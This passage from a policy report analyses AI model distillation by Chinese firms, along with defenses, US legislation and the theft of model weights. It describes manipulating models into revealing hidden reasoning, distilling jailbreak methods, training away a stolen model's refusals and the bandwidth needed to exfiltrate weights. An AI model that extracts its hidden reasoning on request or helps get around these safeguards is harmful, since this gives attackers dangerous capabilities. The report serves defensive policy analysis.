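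Security professionals train on such challenges, so the campaign does not show that Zhipu intended to attack anyone, though the same skill would help an attacker. Anthropic could observe the grading on its own service but has not explained how it learned about the rest. If the account is accurate, strong safeguards protected one model but did not stop the campaign.

In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic also predicted that distillation would help Chinese companies reach advanced cyber capabilities sooner, but the skills it reported Alibaba seeking were reasoning, software engineering and handling long tasks.

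None of these disclosures describes a distillation campaign that sought biological or chemical knowledge. According to Taipei Times, OpenAI's February letter warned that a copied model can lose safeguards in those fields. That warning concerns the copied model, not the questions that distillers asked.

Biological material could still reach a distiller by accident. Anthropic's September report describes a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic presents this as covert access and does not say that the reseller kept the conversation. But some other resellers do keep and sell conversations, and a buyer might receive some about virology.

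A lack of biology questions is also only partly reassuring. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the collected answers contain little about either. Its report includes no measurements, but the claim fits the chemistry results of Kaunismaa and colleagues.

### Reports since the advisory

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its models by manipulating them into reproducing it. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI said the requests did not necessarily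 succeed and gave no success rate. It linked a core group of users to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation.

The 16,000 attempts are far fewer than the millions of exchanges that Anthropic reported. But if even a tenth of the attempts had succeeded, the operators would have had more reasoning traces than the 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues used.

According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers used weaknesses of this kind to recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. They could not repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged their findings. Their work confirms that such extraction was possible, but it does not identify who had done it.

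In late October, the technology publication The Information cited anonymous sources who said DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that similar outputs alone would not establish it. The sources said the two laboratories turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its defenses. The story is plausible, since Zhipu reportedly made a similar switch when Fable's safeguards hindered it, but there is much less evidence for it than for Anthropic's earlier accusations.

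### Chinese responses

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. The Chinese government has mostly defended the practice. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials described distillation to the US Commerce Department as a standard technique at meetings in Chengdu in July. The officials were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). In September, according to Martindale, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

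The officials are right that distillation is standard, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal and is common in other countries. But the American complaint is about false accounts and forbidden access, which a general defense of distillation doesn't address.

A legal scholar at Xiangtan University in China reviewed the terms of service of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and concluded that their bans on distillation were practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what a model does. The scholar proposed that China let its developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. Cheung (2026) describes the proposal in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

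### Chinese documents and military research

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents provides evidence that does not depend on American companies. The Straits Times reports that the documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies developing software to automate the process. They also show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents confirm that the practice is widespread, but they do not verify Anthropic's counts or its claims about particular accounts.

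Cheung also cites tests by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Such answers suggest that the training data contained text from Claude and OpenAI's models. They are weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because people post many chatbot conversations online, where any developer can collect them.

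Cheung's main subject is military research. The most direct example is a paper by members of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit that may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. They distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarize computer code and found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision. In another project, researchers from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They corrected the weaker answers by hand and used the results to improve their own model.

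Other papers describe work closer to offensive use. Academics at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed distilling knowledge of how to jailbreak commercial models into small, fast tools. Their paper surveys existing work, so it is evidence of interest more than of a finished capability. A group that included the PLA's Air Force Engineering University distilled several models into a substitute for a closed model and used the substitute to develop attacks.

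Some of Cheung's citations do not match his claims. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from detectors, but according to its title and his own note, the paper uses distillation to hide tampering in federated learning. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model, and the paper is about concealing that one of them has tampered with it. Three of his other footnotes seem to have been switched, since each cites a paper whose title fits one of the other two claims instead of its own. The papers may well support him once the footnotes are put in order.

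The documented projects used American models that were far behind the frontier by 2026, for tasks such as summarizing code. Cheung argues that they show only the minimum of what China can do, because papers there appear one or two years after the work. His argument is reasonable, but we can't infer from the delay alone what the newer, unpublished work contains. None of the projects he describes distilled an American model for help with biological or chemical weapons.

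Military users can also benefit from distillation without doing it themselves. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen models, and indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user probably affiliated with the PLA asked what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of a single person, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude without telling the user. If a company improves its product by training on an American model's answers, its military customers get the improvement too.

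## What can be done to stop distillation

Monitoring is still the main defense against distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discovered the campaigns they reported by monitoring their own services. Providers also hide some of what their models write. Researchers have proposed changing the models' answers, either to make them worse training material or to leave a mark that shows up in models trained on them. All of these measures can affect ordinary customers.

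### Checking accounts and watching traffic

CNAS describes four kinds of evidence that a provider can use to detect distillation. Prompts may be for worked reasoning or grades in bulk. Account details include the payment method, the age of the account and whether its holder is the person using it. Network data may show a connection from somewhere that doesn't fit the registered address. Behavior over time may show the same template in many accounts, or a sudden move to a newly released model. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic.

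All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A company testing its own product may send thousands of nearly identical prompts, and a university group may want long worked solutions. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every common distillation method also has benign uses, which makes detection hard.

Even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers, because they far outnumber distillers. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers. The provider could ask all its customers for identity documents, but this would take time, reduce their privacy, and exclude some honest customers.

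A provider also sees only part of a large campaign. Many customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts or the answers with Anthropic. Businesses value that promise, but it may prevent Anthropic from noticing distillation there. Routing services such as OpenRouter send one customer's requests to several providers under the router's own credentials. Resellers deliberately conceal their customers, and CNAS found one that lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary business expense.

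Intermediaries cannot hide the prompts themselves from a provider, because its model has to process them. But the provider may still miss a distillation campaign if the matching prompts that would reveal it went to competitors.

Providers could find such matches by sharing what they see. As of April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun to do so, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Just Security notes that they shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. The Stored Communications Act, another federal law, restricts disclosure of customers' messages and records.

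CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on both laws, building on a 2014 statement that cleared the sharing of cybersecurity information. It also proposes a shared database of hashes, modeled on one that technology companies use against terrorist content. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. If two companies compute the same hash, they know they received matching prompts, without showing each other what their customers wrote.

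### Hiding the reasoning

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers a model-written summary of its o-series models' reasoning, and that Anthropic did the same with Claude 4. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which were once widely available.

Hiding a model's reasoning can remove much of the training value of its answers, as the GSM8K experiments showed, but it made much less difference to the student model that learned to use websites. It does even less to stop a distiller who wants a model to grade attempts or clean data, since those tasks may need only a short verdict.

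When a model's reasoning is hidden, honest users can't find the mistake behind a wrong answer, and researchers who study how models reason have less to work with. Hidden reasoning can also leak, as independent researchers showed in July 2026.

### Altering the answers

In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which adjusts the probabilities a model uses to pick each token. The adjustment favors tokens that would make a student model trained on them perform worse.

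To find those tokens, the provider uses a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student. It makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, for example, mathematics. If the worsened copy considers a token more likely than the original does, training on that token would tend to push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher then samples each token with a probability proportional to

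exp(log p / T + λd)

where p is the teacher's own probability for the token and T is the temperature. The number d is positive for tokens that should harm the student and negative for those that should help it, and λ sets the strength of the defense.

In an invented example with two possible tokens at temperature 1, the teacher assigns 60% probability to the first token, which has a d of −1, and 40% to the second, which has a d of +2. With λ at 0.1, the second token's probability rises from 40% to 47%. With λ at 1, it rises to 93%, so the teacher usually outputs the token that was originally less likely. A stronger defense therefore also worsens the answers honest customers receive.

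Libon and colleagues report that in settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of GSM8K problems, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. This is a much better trade-off than making the teacher's answers more random, but no provider could easily impose a 20% drop on all its paying customers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. This protects most customers, but those wrongly suspected may rely on bad answers without knowing it, which leaves them worse off than if the provider had closed their accounts. The agencies also report that Chinese companies try to detect such countermeasures by checking the quality of what they collect.

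Some alterations are already in use. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company silently inserted descriptions of nonexistent tools into some sessions. These were presumably decoys meant to spoil a distiller's training data. The code also summarized the model's reasoning between uses of real tools.

#### How to judge such a defense

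Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defense works without specifying what the distiller can do. They describe a distiller by three things:

- **Query budget:** the total number of requests the distiller can make. Money, rate limits and account closures all restrict it.
- **Data budget:** the number of different prompts available. Good prompts are costly to write, so this can be the tighter limit even for a distiller with plenty of money.
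- **Interface profile:** what a customer can send besides the prompt, what the provider does to the output, and what it returns besides the text.

Anything the distiller does on its own computers counts as free, because the provider has no control over it.

Earlier tests of altered answers nearly always assumed a passive distiller, who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with the original models, data and training settings. They found that a distiller with only the access assumed in the original test could train a significantly better student than first reported. Small changes in access reversed the conclusion about whether the defense worked, even though the researchers had not looked for the strongest possible attack. They cite concurrent work by Allouah and colleagues that also found such defenses much weaker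 against a distiller who adapts.

Their experiment tested one defense on small models with one set of school mathematics problems, so other defenses may do better. It also doesn't show whether altered answers would keep a student model from learning anything useful for an attack. Their warning about false confidence applies more widely, because a company or regulator that relies on a defense tested only against passive distillers may neglect more effective measures.

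### Marks that survive training

A provider can also put a statistical watermark in its text, a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. In a well-known version by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two lists before each token, depending on the token that came before. The model then slightly favors one list, called green. If each list contains half the vocabulary, unmarked text should take about half its tokens from the green lists. For a text of n tokens, of which g are green, the test statistic is

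z = (g − n/2) / (½√n)

A 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z of 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

A student trained on a lot of watermarked text may learn to favor the same green tokens as its teacher. The preference would probably be weaker in the student, so an investigator would need more text to detect it. If the student chose green tokens 51% of the time, reaching a z-score of 4.2 would take about 45,000 tokens, which anyone with access to the model could easily collect.

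Watermarks barely reduce the quality of ordinary prose, where several words often work equally well. In code and mathematics, the subjects distillers have mostly asked about, there may be only one correct token, so the model must omit the watermark or risk an error. The watermark is also weaker in the student's output when the teacher's answers are a small part of the student's training data.

Watermarks would help most with attribution, since the public must now trust the providers' own records. But a watermark match does not prove that a company ran a distillation campaign, since the marked text may have come from public posts. If a provider published its secret watermarking rule so that others could check its accusations, distillers would also learn what to remove. A match also comes too late to prevent the transfer of capabilities.

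### Small collections and dangerous subjects

Most of these defenses work best against large campaigns, which produce repeated prompts, linked payments and sudden changes in traffic. Someone who wanted 1,000 examples could collect them in a month at about 33 requests a day, which is normal for a busy customer. They might need only one account, so there would be no network of accounts to find.

Providers mainly restrict what Libon and colleagues call the query budget. A limit of 100,000 requests would cripple an industrial campaign, but it would still allow the 59,000 answers from which Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000. Sharing hashes between companies would do little against questions that one person wrote for one model.

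For dangerous subjects, providers can screen requests by content as well as volume. A single question about making a pathogen more transmissible can trigger a filter, whoever sends it. This makes it hard to collect openly dangerous answers, even in small numbers. But the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggests that answers to harmless questions can also strengthen a dangerous ability. A modest number of such questions would not stand out by volume or content.

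A provider could also require customers to prove their identity and purpose before using its models' strongest abilities in biology or cyber work. Legitimate scientists would bear most of the inconvenience, but the provider would need to check far fewer people than if the rule applied to every customer.

### What Washington has done

The White House sent its April 23, 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. It imposes no penalties, but it commits the administration to telling AI companies what it knows about distillers and their tactics, helping companies coordinate, developing best practices with them and "exploring" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory partly fulfilled the first commitment by naming six Chinese companies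 and describing how they got access.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign entities that have extracted abilities from American models, along with the networks that supply fraudulent accounts. It would also publish their names and set up a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to report attacks.

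Officials would then have to decide whether to put the named entities on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The president could also choose to use emergency economic powers to block their property and transactions. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

The bill, H.R. 8283, had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage on November 15 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four chip-export bills that lawmakers were trying to add, and H.R. 8283 is not one of them. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors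 will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. The unanimous committee vote suggests it could find support there.

A newer bipartisan proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that distinguishes it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

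#### Would sanctions work?

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that technical defenses can't deter companies that gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing when a provider catches them. It recommends first adding these companies to the Entity List, then imposing full financial sanctions only if they don't stop.

The first step may achieve little. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not currently treat API answers as a controlled export, so the law might not prohibit American companies from serving a listed firm. Zhipu AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, yet Anthropic reported that Zhipu was still distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. CNAS therefore wants Congress to pass a second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to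 remote use.

Full sanctions would hurt more, but China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The US may also hold back for diplomatic reasons. An analyst quoted by PBS in April thought President Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi Jinping shortly before a visit to Beijing.

### Why existing law fits poorly

Sokhansanj argues that none of the usual intellectual property laws covers distillation well, although American companies call it theft. Copyright protects a model's code, which the distiller never sees, but generally not the model's answers, because they have no human author. Patent law doesn't fit well either, because collecting answers doesn't copy a patented method.

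Trade secret law requires the owner to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, but a provider sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj places *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes, near the outer limit of this law. A federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of publicly available quotes, but the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved allegations of copied code.

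He wrote in July that the argument would be stronger if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. OpenAI has since reported attempts to obtain it. If an attempt succeeded, a company would have a better trade secret claim than it has over ordinary answers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Violating a provider's terms of service is therefore usually not enough to break the law. Sokhansanj sees a better case against someone who returns under a false identity after the provider cuts off their access, because the offense is then evading the ban, not training a model. Even with a strong case, the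 law would be difficult to enforce against defendants in China.

### The objection from open research

Lambert's *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) accepts that providers should stop people from breaking into accounts or extracting hidden reasoning. He objects to calling this a "distillation attack", because distillation is an ordinary part of AI research and the name could make all of it look criminal. He prefers the terms "jailbreaking" or "API abuse".

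Lambert's institute trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models, and Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight ones. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had partly distilled from OpenAI. Providers' terms generally forbid using their models to build competing ones, but Lambert knows of only one prominent case, before the recent Chinese ones, where a provider restricted corporate accounts for breaking this rule.

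Distillation is also hard to define. A researcher might use GPT to make training data for a small program that converts PDF files to text, use that program to prepare a much larger dataset, and train a new model on it. Lambert asks whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT. A vague law could discourage a university or small company from releasing such a model, while Chinese companies would probably carry on as before.

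He is most worried about losing the Chinese open-weight models that many Western academics and small businesses depend on. Legal uncertainty could be enough to deter users, even without an outright ban. He estimates that American replacements would take at least six months to build and attract users, and that many researchers would have moved to closed systems by then.

CNAS answers this kind of objection by defining adversarial distillation narrowly, as large-scale extraction for foreign adversaries. It wants any sanctions order to use that definition to protect legitimate research. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, similarly says the bill distinguishes lawful distillation from extraction attacks.

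This mostly answers the worry about an American academic who distills a model for research. It is less help to an academic who depends on a Chinese model, because sanctions on the developer could make the model legally risky to use, even for innocent users. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, one of the supportive Just Security articles, acknowledges that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and suggests licenses and transition periods to limit the damage.

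Critics also want changes to the bill itself. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that they think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of private terms of service, which companies can change whenever they like. They want it to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction, a public summary of the evidence against each listed entity, and explicit protection for open-source and safety research. These changes would help address Lambert's concern about vague rules and still allow action against the campaigns Anthropic described.

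### Less danger or a longer lead?

Sokhansanj supports measures that secure access to models, share information about fraud and punish unlawful conduct, but opposes new property rights in model outputs. Such rights would let companies that trained their models on other people's writing stop others from training on those models' outputs. They would also add little protection against dangerous capabilities, since a lawsuit over intellectual property is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

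A ban on training competing models has a similar weakness. It applies to a company that builds a rival office assistant, but the company could misuse the original model without violating the ban. Filters for dangerous requests and identity checks for sensitive abilities address the danger more directly, because they apply to requests whether or not the customer intends to train a model.

Acting against industrial campaigns could also reduce danger, because a large laboratory may publish the weights of a distilled model. Slowing the laboratory would delay publication and give defenders more time. The benefit depends on how far distillation advances the laboratory's dangerous capabilities, which no outsider has measured. The delay would also protect American companies' revenue, so their support for these measures is weak evidence that the measures would improve safety.

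H.R. 8283 would do little about a domestic group that collects a small set of answers, because the bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting features of closed, American-owned models. The group might never appear in a sanctions assessment, and its main obstacle would be the provider's own safeguards. Those safeguards matter less if an open-weight model already offers the same help.

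## Theft of model weights

CNAS points out that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and insider-threat programs to protect their weights, and that distillation gets around these defenses because a distiller never accesses the weights. Theft also gets around the defenses against distillation, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers without sending the provider another request.

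### What a stolen model includes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), focuses on weights because they combine everything that makes a frontier model expensive, including computing power, data and better training methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is far less information and many more employees need to know it. A thief might also be able to work it out from the stolen weights.

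A stolen copy would recover 100% of the gap on every test, including tests of skills that no distiller thought to ask about. The thief can train away its refusals and ask it thousands of questions about pathogens without any provider noticing.

The thief can also distill the stolen model, under much better conditions than an API customer has. The thief can read the model's full reasoning and record the probability of every possible token, as the method of Hinton and colleagues requires, and would face no query limits or account closures. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, generating 6.4 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for R1's training set, would cost at most $32,000, compared with $256,000 at the list price of a leading model in November 2026. Newer models may cost more to run than RAND estimated. The thief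 could also train the stolen model further instead of distilling it.

### What the thief still lacks

The weights file doesn't include the training data, practice tasks or hardware, and it gives only hints of the training methods. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. It adds that a stolen method can improve several generations of models if the recipient can train them. A small group would therefore gain far more from stolen weights, while a rival laboratory might eventually gain more from the methods.

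A stolen model also stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief can improve it, and obtaining the developer's next version requires another theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a competitor could match a two-year-old stolen model with an eighth of the original computing power.

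A stolen model would therefore lose its commercial value quickly, but it might remain dangerous. Advice that helps someone grow a pathogen today will probably still work in two years. The danger from cyberattacks can fall, however, because defenders can fix the software flaws that a particular model can find.

### Moving the file

Toner's estimate of several terabytes for a leading model makes the file large enough to slow a thief down. Take a file of two terabytes and a connection that carries 100 megabits a second. A byte is eight bits, so the transfer takes

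8 × 2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 160,000 seconds

or about 44 hours. The time depends directly on the speed of the connection:

| Connection speed | Time to move two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

Model weights are much larger than the answers a service sends to its customers, so defenders can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. A service that writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, needs only 32 megabits a second for its answers. A thief who tried to hide in this traffic by adding a tenth to it would need 58 days to remove two terabytes, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

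Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. A thief can also shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 reduces the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time at 100 megabits a second to 11 hours, with some loss of quality. The limits also don't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive and walking out with it.

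### Running the file

A model answers at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. An Nvidia H100, which many AI companies use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the thief would need four servers, or 32 chips with 2.56 terabytes of memory in total. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the thief would pay $80 an hour, or about $58,000 a month. The 500-gigabyte version would fit on a single server.

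A company with millions of customers has to run many copies of its model at once, but a thief who wants private help with an attack needs only one. Running a stolen frontier model takes roughly the hardware of a modest research project, such as the 16 H100s that Muennighoff and colleagues used for their small distillation experiment. The cost would stop most lone novices, but it would be a minor obstacle for a state, a criminal syndicate or a well-funded extremist group, which would have more difficulty getting the weights.

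### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies to find out how hard it is to steal model weights. It listed 38 attack methods, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. The methods include stealing passwords, bribing employees, getting an accomplice hired, and tampering with software that the company buys from others. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

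RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, restricted access to sensitive files |
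| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
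| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, and RAND warns that it doesn't cover insiders, one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 is meant to reduce that risk by limiting the number of people who can access the weights. Some of the experts wanted to cut that number to a few dozen or fewer, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers need to experiment on the models, so a tight limit slows the company's own work.

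At SL4, the company no longer trusts ordinary software and hardware at the most critical points. One of the main measures is confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip processes it. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use.

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Disconnecting weights from the outside world is the surest way to protect them from a foreign state, but a model that customers use over the internet can't be completely disconnected. RAND concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

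These judgments are expert opinion, not measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

The levels also describe protection against a single operation, but an attacker can try again. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 SL4-class operations a year. If a laboratory had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 64%. Twenty operations at the full $10 million each would cost $200 million, about as much as training Gemini Ultra reportedly did.

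### What laboratories say about their security

Anthropic made one of the more specific security claims in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so it did not claim protection from the state agencies in RAND's two highest classes.

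Outsiders have little information with which to check such claims. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that laboratories' security levels are not public. The speaker adds that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though laboratories will increasingly keep them inside data centers. RAND makes server-only storage part of SL2, the second of its five security levels, so a laboratory that kept weights on laptops would not meet even that level. This is one speaker's account, and it may not apply to any laboratory's most capable model.

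Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that American AI companies were still vulnerable to intrusions and insiders. At the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters report, that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' model weights, and for details of the companies' defenses. His need to ask suggests that the companies had disclosed little. They did not immediately respond to Reuters.

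Some of the work since 2024 turns RAND's levels into requirements that a company can build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for the highest level. It argues that AI data centers need their own rules, which companies can update and which interfere as little as possible with their work. A standard doesn't ensure that companies meet it. A laboratory that assesses itself provides neither verification nor enforcement, which another RAND report identifies as essential parts of a system that gets companies to comply. That report draws on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries.

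### Known leaks and thefts

The public record includes several serious losses, but they involve quite different things:

| Incident | What the recipient got | How it got out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Someone posted files that Meta had shared with approved researchers |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Training methods | An intruder got into internal communication channels |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Confidential files, many of them about AI chips | An employee, Linwei Ding, took them |
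| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | A customer's employee posted them |
| Mercor, 2026 | Data, much of it probably useful for training | Hackers broke into the company |

RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing LLaMA and Mistral. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to someone outside the company. Meta shared LLaMA with researchers who applied for it, and the files were circulating publicly about a week later. Mistral said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The leaks show that a developer's control over the weights depends on the least careful person who has a copy, but they don't show that anyone could break into a developer's servers.

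The OpenAI intruder took methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An attacker who reads a company's internal messages may therefore learn valuable methods without access to the weights.

In January 2026, Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Toner reports that he took large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's TPU chips. Such designs have limited use without access to an advanced chip factory, and they don't give anyone a model to run. But the case is relevant to weights because Ding took material for months from one of the world's largest technology companies while working there. RAND puts such insiders in its third class of attacker.

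In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI companies. That is twice the size of the weights file in the calculation above, so a file of several terabytes is not too big to steal. As a supplier, however, Mercor may have watched its outgoing traffic less closely than a frontier laboratory watches the machines that hold its weights. The stolen data would directly help only someone who can train a large model.

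#### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading closed model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Alper reports few known cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights. A November report on Chinese AI models by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) lists five main findings. One is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, but none of the five mentions stolen weights. The report also has a classified annex.

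The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions continue for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of top state operations. A victim might also keep a theft quiet for commercial reasons. If a state used stolen weights only inside its intelligence services, outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

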